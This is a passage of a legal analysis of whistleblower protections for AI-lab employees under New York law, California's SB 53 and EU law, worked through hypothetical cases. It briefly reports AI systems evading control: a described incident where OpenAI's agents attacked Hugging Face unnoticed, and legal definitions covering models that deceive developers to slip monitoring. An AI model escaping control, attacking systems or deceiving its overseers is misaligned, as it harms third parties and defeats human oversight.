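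The summary doesn't mention New York's ban on deceptive business practices, though her general authority is broad enough to include it. The two data and hacking laws would rarely cover a skipped test.

James also invites more reports than New York law protects. Section 740's danger test still applies, and so does its usual requirement to tell the employer first. Someone who reads the alert and goes straight to the portal could lose her protection unless an exception applies. Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but an employer may still guess who wrote the report.

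### Applying the argument to the cases

Case A best fits a deception claim. The promise was specific, and it was still in the published framework when the developer broke it. If the developer didn't disclose the breach, the employee has a reasonable argument that it misled customers. Materiality is the weak point in her argument, but she could strengthen it with evidence that the company used its framework to win business.

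The wording of an employee's report could also matter. She doesn't have to name a statute, but a message saying only "we didn't follow our framework" looks like a complaint about company policy. If she writes that the company is telling customers it ran a test that it didn't run, her message is evidence that she believed the conduct was unlawful. Suspecting a violation of law also helps her qualify for the federal trade secret immunity.

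The researcher in case C has a weaker argument. Her company can say that it meant the promise and still had time to keep it, and that nobody picks a chatbot because of the developer's research budget. She could compare the pledge to a company's claim that it gives part of its sales to charity, which some buyers care about. But those buyers usually know that their purchase triggers a donation, and the pledge offered customers nothing so direct. Her argument is much stronger if the company was still advertising the full promised share while its records showed that her team received a fraction of it. Investors may have cared more than customers did, which is a matter for securities law.

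Case B hardly fits the definition of consumer deception. Customers can't be misled by a promise they never heard, and a rival relying on a private agreement is not a consumer choosing a product. The engineer would have a consumer-law argument only if the company had also made a public statement, such as an announcement that it had paused large training runs while the cluster she maintained was running one.

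## What does California's SB 53 protect when a developer departs from its own safety framework?

If California's SB 53 covers the employer of the tester in case A, skipping a test that the company's safety framework requires is itself illegal, and section 1102.5 protects her when she reports it. She wouldn't have to explain why customers care about the test, as she would in a consumer-law claim.

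Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

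### How a company's own document becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

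The company decides what to promise on each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach" because the bill sets no safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer can therefore write an undemanding framework, but must follow it. The legislature observed in the bill that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made this kind of promise binding.

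A large developer that doesn't comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which may not deter it. But an employee's protection doesn't depend on the size of the fine.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely repeats a claim without checking it may still break the law.

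This exception covers only statements. If a framework requires a test, a company can't excuse skipping it by showing that its managers honestly believed the test was unnecessary.

Employees can often check a company's claims against what they saw at work. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework, the results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If the company skipped a promised test, it will either leave the test out of the summary or falsely claim to have run it. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but some employees will have seen the full version.

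### Reporting a violation or a danger

SB 53 is a state statute, so any employee can report a violation of it under section 1102.5, as the legislature confirmed in the act. The legislature also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. Under that section, a smaller group, called covered employees, can report a violation of SB 53 or a danger that involves no violation of law.

| | Reporting a violation (§ 1102.5) | Reporting a danger (§ 1107.1) |
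|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| What | A violation of SB 53 or another law | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
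| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law | Reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists |
| Remedies | Her job back, lost pay, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Legal fees and early court orders, plus the Labor Code's other remedies on LawAI's reading |

A covered employee who reports a danger, but not a violation, to California's Office of Emergency Services may have no protection, even though SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Section 1107.1 doesn't list the office as a recipient. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who reports a violation to the office, because it covers reports to any government agency.

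The attorney general's whistleblower hotline is safer because it accepts both kinds of report. During the initial review, officials must keep the caller's identity and her employer's name confidential. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, but the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

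An employee could be fully protected for reporting a danger even if no authority has the power to act on the report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company broke no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

If the company fires her, the contributing-factor standard applies under either section. Section 1107.1 also lets her ask a judge for a temporary order against the retaliation while her case is pending. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from reporting, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. An early order could be worth more to an employee about to lose unvested equity than winning at trial two years later.

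The act also prohibits a frontier developer from having a covered employee sign away her right to make these reports. Agreements of this kind prompted the 2024 open letter.

### Who is a covered employee?

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
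- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A member of a team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons is clearly a "covered employee", but many other cases are uncertain. LawAI's possible readings of the term range from only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risk to anyone with some responsibility for information security, because stolen model weights can cause property loss. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but that a court may have to decide. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally, which supports a broader reading.

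Section 1102.5 covers an employee who reports a violation, whatever her job is, so she doesn't have to settle this question. The question matters when the framework is silent or ambiguous and she can base her report only on the danger.

### How large must the danger be?

The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

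- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented among state laws that protect reports of danger. Taken literally, the law doesn't protect an employee who expects 49 deaths, or one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large, because the model is acting with human oversight.

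The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, not proof that the catastrophe would happen. But the statute gives no figure for how likely the catastrophe must be. Two competent researchers with the same test results could disagree about whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.01 percent, and neither could be sure a court would treat the risk as material. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

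The danger test covers more models than the framework duty does. A framework has to cover only models above the 10^26 threshold, while the danger test in section 1107.1 applies to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller model even if her company's framework doesn't mention that model.

### The anonymous internal channel

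Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report violations and catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company. LawAI thinks other employees can probably use it to report violations too. The company must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

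This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint. If a tester reports a skipped test in March, the board should hear about it by the end of June, and directors who do nothing can't later claim they weren't told.

But an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, while to win a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 she also needs reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company fires her.

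### Which promises SB 53 leaves out

A developer doesn't violate SB 53 by breaking a promise that isn't in its framework, unless it also makes a false statement that the act bans. Developers make many safety promises in blog posts, interviews and private agreements, and they don't have to include these in the framework. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, so a promise about children's safety or the accuracy of medical answers will usually fall outside it.

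Vague wording weakens a claim under SB 53, as it does under consumer law. A company that promises only "appropriate evaluations" can call almost any amount of testing appropriate. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking specific promises but not for making vague ones, lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to publish or follow a framework, but it may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, although an employee of a smaller one can still report a violation. A company that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under the act.

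It isn't always obvious which companies qualify. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably out of date after a year of larger training runs. An employee who wrongly but reasonably thinks her company is large enough could still have protection under section 1102.5, because that section applies to all employers. Section 1107.1 applies only if her employer is a frontier developer.

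SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, such as outside testers. An earlier version did, but legislators removed that protection before the bill passed. The act also doesn't protect a whistleblower's family. LawAI considers this a serious gap in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

### Changing the framework instead of breaking it

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, but the developer can change that framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification.

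Under SB 53, a large developer can lawfully drop a safety commitment by publishing the change with its reasons. While the law was in force, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A researcher who complained that this was a serious retreat, as many people outside the company thought, would therefore not be reporting a violation.

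In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53. This is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company said would remain voluntary. An Anthropic employee who discovers a broken promise therefore has to check which document contains it. If the promise appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, breaking it doesn't by itself violate SB 53, although a false claim to be following the policy still might.

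The 30-day period can also make it unclear which version of the framework applies. Suppose a company drops a test from its framework on Monday, releases an untested model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework four weeks later. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. A tester who saw only the old version on the company's website would have good grounds to think the release broke the law. She could also argue that the old version had become a false statement about how the company manages risk. No reported decision settles whether the company or the tester is right, but her belief looks reasonable either way.

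An employee who learns that her company plans to skip a safety test has the strongest case while the company is still bound by its promise to run it. She has much less to rely on once the company publishes a new version of its framework that drops the promise.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

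OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that ability.

OpenAI's explanation may be true, but it would be troubling if courts freely accepted it as a defense. The company wrote the framework, so resolving every ambiguity in its favor would reward careless drafting. On the other hand, companies would write even vaguer frameworks if the state fined them whenever an outsider found a stricter reading. A court could avoid both problems by asking how an informed reader would have understood the text when the company published it.

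An employee could have protection even if OpenAI is right. Suppose an engineer had read the framework as the Midas Project did and told the attorney general that the release broke the law. She would need reasonable cause to believe this, and the framework's plain wording would be good evidence that she had it. Her case would be weaker if the people who wrote the framework had already explained the intended meaning to her and shown her the tests, but she might not have to accept their explanation.

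### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's office, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Although the attack looked like the kind of event SB 53 was written for, the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

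Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if the harm has reached the catastrophic level. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. During the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

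An employee who told the state that OpenAI had failed to report the attack would therefore have described conduct that SB 53 allows. She could still argue that she had reasonably read the definition differently, at least before the state gave its view.

She would have had a better case if she had reported how the company ran its tests. If any of the internal policies the state accuses OpenAI of breaking were part of the published framework, breaking them violated SB 53 regardless of how much harm followed. Breaking policies that appeared only in internal manuals did not violate the framework.

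Section 1107.1 could also have protected a covered employee who warned of the danger before the attack, because it covers risks that have not yet caused harm. The act lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one of the paths to catastrophe. She would have needed evidence that escaped agents could cause over $1 billion in damage or seriously injure more than 50 people. Knowing only that the test environment was easy to escape would probably not have been enough.

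### The lawsuits so far

The title page of the state's complaint over the attack does not cite SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a violation of another statute. However, the $1 million penalty for breaking a framework appears to be unused so far.

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the state. If the state's account is right, the state may need employees to tell it whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

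Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups want a court order against the companies. They could not collect SB 53's penalty even if they proved a violation, because only the attorney general can sue for it.

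A retaliation suit against xAI shows how an employee has to argue without SB 53. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. The firing was in September 2025, months before the act took effect. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

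Kim's complaint says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He has to connect his safety concerns to future violations of other laws. An employee who made similar complaints today could cite the part of the framework that the company had broken, if the framework contained a relevant promise.

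### Did the legislature narrow the law too much?

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. The new bill was narrower from the start, and legislators cut it further to meet industry objections. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener said choosing the narrower law had been a mistake, according to Pho.

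The loss of the audits matters most when a developer breaks its own commitments. Without an auditor, outsiders rely heavily on the company's own account of whether it followed its framework, and on employees willing to contradict that account.

Industry critics thought even the reduced bill went too far. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, warned that the law could discourage startups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz praised some of its provisions for startups but said it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. These objections hardly apply to the duty to follow a framework, since that duty covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the law provided "real accountability".

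Some defenders see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but adds that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

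LawAI is more critical of the whistleblower sections, which it considers only a partial success. It credits SB 53 with greatly increasing the number of safety problems that employees can report, but objects that the law doesn't make clear which employees it covers, sets a high threshold for danger and doesn't protect contractors.

Most of LawAI's objections concern reports of danger. The act works fairly well for an employee who finds that a developer has broken a promise in its framework, because she can report the violation whatever her job is and however small the risk. Her bigger worries are whether the promise is in the framework at all and whether it is worded specifically enough.

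### The cases under SB 53

Case A is now strong if the company is a large frontier developer. Unless the framework allowed an exception, skipping the promised test violates the act even if the model turns out to be safe. The employee can report the violation to her manager, the attorney general or another government agency under section 1102.5. She is also very probably a covered employee, because she is on the testing team.

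Her company's best defences would be that it had changed the framework before the release, or that the model was too small for the framework to apply. If the company honestly believed another team had run the test, that belief might excuse a false statement about the test, but not the failure to run it.

In the earlier variation of case A, where the previous model gave effective help with making a biological weapon, section 1107.1 would probably protect the San Francisco tester even if the company had never promised to test the new model. Help with biological weapons is one of the dangers the act lists, such a weapon could injure more than 50 people, and the earlier results give her reasonable cause for concern. The company could reply that the model's answers were already publicly available. If that were true, they would fall outside the act's definition.

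In case B, SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep its agreement with its rivals. If the company had also put the pause in its framework, the cluster engineer could report the breach as a violation. Otherwise she would need to find a false statement by the company. The act's ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so she could argue that the company broke the law if it privately assured its rivals that it was still observing the pause. The assurance would have to concern catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and no court appears to have considered whether the ban covers such private statements.

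She would struggle to report the training run as a danger. She is unlikely to be a covered employee unless she also helps to protect the model's weights or has a similar duty. Even then, she would need evidence that this run posed a catastrophic risk, and the agreement to delay it would not be enough evidence.

A framework doesn't have to include a research budget, so the broken pledge in case C probably doesn't violate it. As under consumer law, the researcher has a better argument if the company claimed that it was already delivering the full share. If the company made that claim in 2026 and described the research as part of its work on catastrophic risk, the claim could be a materially false statement about how it manages that risk.

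## What does European Union law protect?

SB 53 mostly holds developers to safety duties they wrote themselves, while the European Union's AI Act sets its own. An employee in the EU who reports a broken promise therefore needs good grounds to think that her company also broke one of the act's rules. If she has them, EU law protects her better in most respects than the American laws described so far.

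The relevant rules apply to developers that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. Article 53 of the act covers technical documentation, copyright and training data. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Their developers must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

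### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

The EU AI Act contains almost no whistleblower rules of its own. Article 87 is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the act (Springlex, *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

Before that date, protection depended on whether the report also concerned another EU law. The European Commission warned AI workers that the directive would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until August, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security, so it could have protected an employee who reported, for example, that her company was illegally training a model on customers' private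 messages.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law. That argument now matters only to people who reported before August 2026.

### What counts as a breach

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules the directive covers. In a guide for AI workers, Koivula and Koch describe the second part as protecting the spirit of the law.

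The second part could help an employee whose company keeps a promise in form only. For example, a company might promise in its safety framework to get an outside evaluation before each release, then give the evaluator two days with a version of the model that refuses most questions. The company can claim it evaluated the model, as Article 55 requires, but the evaluation could hardly have found anything.

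The wording is much less useful when a promise matches no rule. The definition concerns the purpose of the rules, and a company that drops a precaution they never required hasn't evaded any of them. An employee could argue that the AI Act exists to protect health and safety, so breaking any safety promise defeats its purpose. But if a court accepted that argument, almost every voluntary safety commitment would become binding EU law, which legislators could have enacted openly if they had wanted it.

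The employee needs only a reasonable belief that her information was true and fell within the directive's scope. Most American statutes also require only a reasonable belief. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, so a tester who learns that her company will release a model without a required evaluation can report it before the release.

The directive has no separate danger test like New York's. Article 55 of the AI Act makes up for much of this, because a developer that knows its model poses a serious systemic risk and does nothing is probably breaking its duty to reduce that risk.

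### Who can report, and to whom

The directive protects many people American laws often leave out. It covers contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, unpaid trainees, job applicants and former employees, as long as they learned of the breach through work. An unpaid red-teamer would probably qualify. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report.

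European Union law also protects companies connected to the whistleblower, and the retaliation it forbids includes canceling a contract. If someone at an outside testing firm reports a developer, the developer can't lawfully punish the firm by ending its contract.

An employee can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Governments must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the breach and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but the choice is still hers. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Using this channel is safer than only telling a manager, because the directive protects internal reports that follow its procedures and may not cover a remark in a meeting.

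National authorities have similar deadlines, though they can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

### Going public

The directive also protects some people who go public, which Ganz and Koch call unprecedented in the United States. An employee qualifies in any of these situations:

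- She reported to an authority, whether or not she told the company first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline for feedback.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

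The danger condition may be more useful to AI workers than the three-month wait, because a company could release a model and replace it in that time. A tester would have a good argument that it applies if her company were about to publish the weights of a model that had failed a required test, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Her argument would be weaker if customers could use the model only through the company's servers, since the company could switch it off.

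Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented these conditions differently, often making public disclosure a last resort. The conditions also apply only to breaches, so the directive does not protect an employee who tells a newspaper about a broken promise that infringed no EU rule.

### If the company retaliates

Under the directive, an employee who sues has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds for its action. The directive sets no time limit on this presumption, while California's covers only the first 90 days after a report. The directive would therefore help a researcher who loses her job in a reorganization eight months after reporting.

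The company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Sharing a log that shows nobody ran a test would normally meet this condition, but sharing the model's weights would not. The immunity doesn't cover getting the information through a separate crime, such as hacking a colleague's account. She also can't sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement.

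National law determines what a whistleblower can win, but it must offer full compensation and let her seek temporary relief while the case continues. According to Koivula and Koch, remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, and some countries add further damages. The directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

### When a departure from the Code of Practice is an infringement

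Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

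The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, carry out the measures in it and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. So a signatory that skips a test it promised in its framework has usually departed from the Code too.

That isn't automatically an infringement, because neither document is law. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act, and by the same logic departing from it doesn't prove an infringement. The departure is an infringement only if it left one of the act's own duties unmet.

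If a company skipped its test for biological weapons risk without replacing it, it probably failed to evaluate the model as Article 55 requires. If it ran a better test instead, it probably complied, and the Code recognizes that developers may find better methods. If it promised three rounds of testing and ran two, whether it complied depends on whether two were enough, and experts could disagree about that.

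Some promises go beyond what the act requires. Suppose a company promises in its framework to publish every test result in full within a week of a release. The Code requires only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the company published its full results a month late, it would break its promise but probably wouldn't break any EU rule.

The law is less clear about incident reporting. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after they learn that their model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face appears to fit this description, although California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as serious harm to property, and its definition doesn't mention cyberattacks. A signatory that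 missed the deadline could argue that it had broken the Code but not the act. An employee who reported the delay would still have reasonable grounds to believe that the signatory had broken the act, because the Commission has endorsed the Code as a way to comply with it.

A signatory can change its framework, as a developer can under SB 53, but it has to record how and why, and the new version must still be state of the art. Article 55 also applies whatever the framework contains, so a company that deletes its promise to evaluate a model still has a duty to evaluate it.

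Signatories must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and record any departures and the reasons for them. If a tester knows that her company skipped a test and sees that the next assessment omits this, she has evidence that someone may be concealing it.

### Companies that didn't sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

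A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act, but has to show by other means that it meets them. Meta never agreed to follow the Code, so an employee there can't report a departure from it. She can report that Meta skipped something Article 55 requires, and use the Code as evidence of what the Commission considers adequate. If Meta has told the AI Office that it complies by following its own framework, a departure from that framework would be almost as useful to her as a departure from the Code would be to an employee of a company that signed.

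### The Code's promise not to retaliate

The Code includes a weak commitment about whistleblowers. Signatories agree to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the Code lists seven examples of its signs. One is informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she has reasonable grounds to believe is true.

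As written, the Code's non-retaliation example is wider than the directive, because it covers information about a risk even if nobody has broken a law. But the Code gives non-retaliation only as an example of how to promote a healthy risk culture, so a company could argue that it did so in other ways. If the company fired an employee for warning the AI Office about a risk that broke no law, she probably couldn't sue over this commitment, but she could report her dismissal to the AI Office as a sign that the company wasn't following the Code.

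### The AI Office's reporting tool

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought existing whistleblower protection was inadequate. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to create its own channel for AI workers. The office opened one in November 2025.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the channel as open to people with a professional connection to the developer of a general-purpose model or of certain AI systems. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among these people. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

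The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI, three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had some input into the tool's policies, finds the safeguards promising but can't verify that they work in practice.

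The AI Office's general complaints form is separate from this tool. The form requires a name and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It is therefore the wrong place for an employee to report a skipped evaluation.

The whistleblower tool also accepts reports of activities that could endanger health or public trust, even if those activities don't break the AI Act. The directive doesn't protect employees who make these reports unless the reports also concern a breach of a law it covers, so anonymity may be their only protection.

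### Staff in California and London

An employee in California can use the tool, but AIWI warns that she won't get EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch think protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. On their reading, the directive covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works abroad under an EU employment contract, regardless of citizenship. The directive doesn't spell out these rules, so an employer could contest them.

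California's section 1102.5 doesn't cover violations of EU law, so a tester in San Francisco would do better to report a skipped test to the state's attorney general as a violation of SB 53. She could also tell the AI Office, but that report might not give her a retaliation claim.

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, and has its own whistleblower rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996. These protect a worker who reasonably believes she is disclosing a breach of a legal obligation and that the disclosure is in the public interest. The obligation can arise under another country's law. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore have protection under British law if she told her employer that it was infringing the AI Act. Reporting to the AI Office would be riskier, because it isn't on the British list of regulators, so she would have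 to meet stricter conditions, similar to those for going to the press.

### Differences between member states

Even inside the EU, an employee normally sues under her own country's law, because a directive requires governments to pass laws and doesn't by itself bind private employers. Every member state had done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. But they cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in the breaches covered and the protection against retaliation.

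An annex to the directive lists many of the EU laws it covers. The EU added the Digital Markets Act to the annex when it adopted that law in 2022, but it hasn't added the AI Act. A national law that copies the annex may therefore omit the AI Act until the country amends its law. An employee could reply that Article 87 of the AI Act applies directly and that courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as possible. She would have a good argument, but she might have to go to court to establish it.

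Countries can also decide whether their authorities must accept anonymous reports. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not named a specialist authority for AI reports, but its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could receive them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the day Article 87 took effect. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Developers of models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An employee who reports a missing evaluation of one of these older models may therefore not yet be reporting an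 infringement.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. A company can be fined for replying with incorrect or misleading information. An employee who knows that her company falsely told the office it had run a test would therefore have a strong case for protection if she reported it.

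By early December 2026, no fine against a general-purpose model developer and no retaliation case based on Article 87 appeared to be public. The AI Office also doesn't appear to have published how many reports its tool has received. The Office may need such reports to learn of incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

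### The cases under EU law

The three employees would have to work in the EU, or under an EU contract, to rely on the directive.

Case A is strong if the model has systemic risk, because Article 55 requires an evaluation whether or not the company signed the Code. The company might reply that its tests of an earlier model were still valid, since the Code doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that remain appropriate. This reply would be weak if the new model were much more capable. If the earlier model had also given effective help with making a biological weapon, the tester might have grounds to go public immediately.

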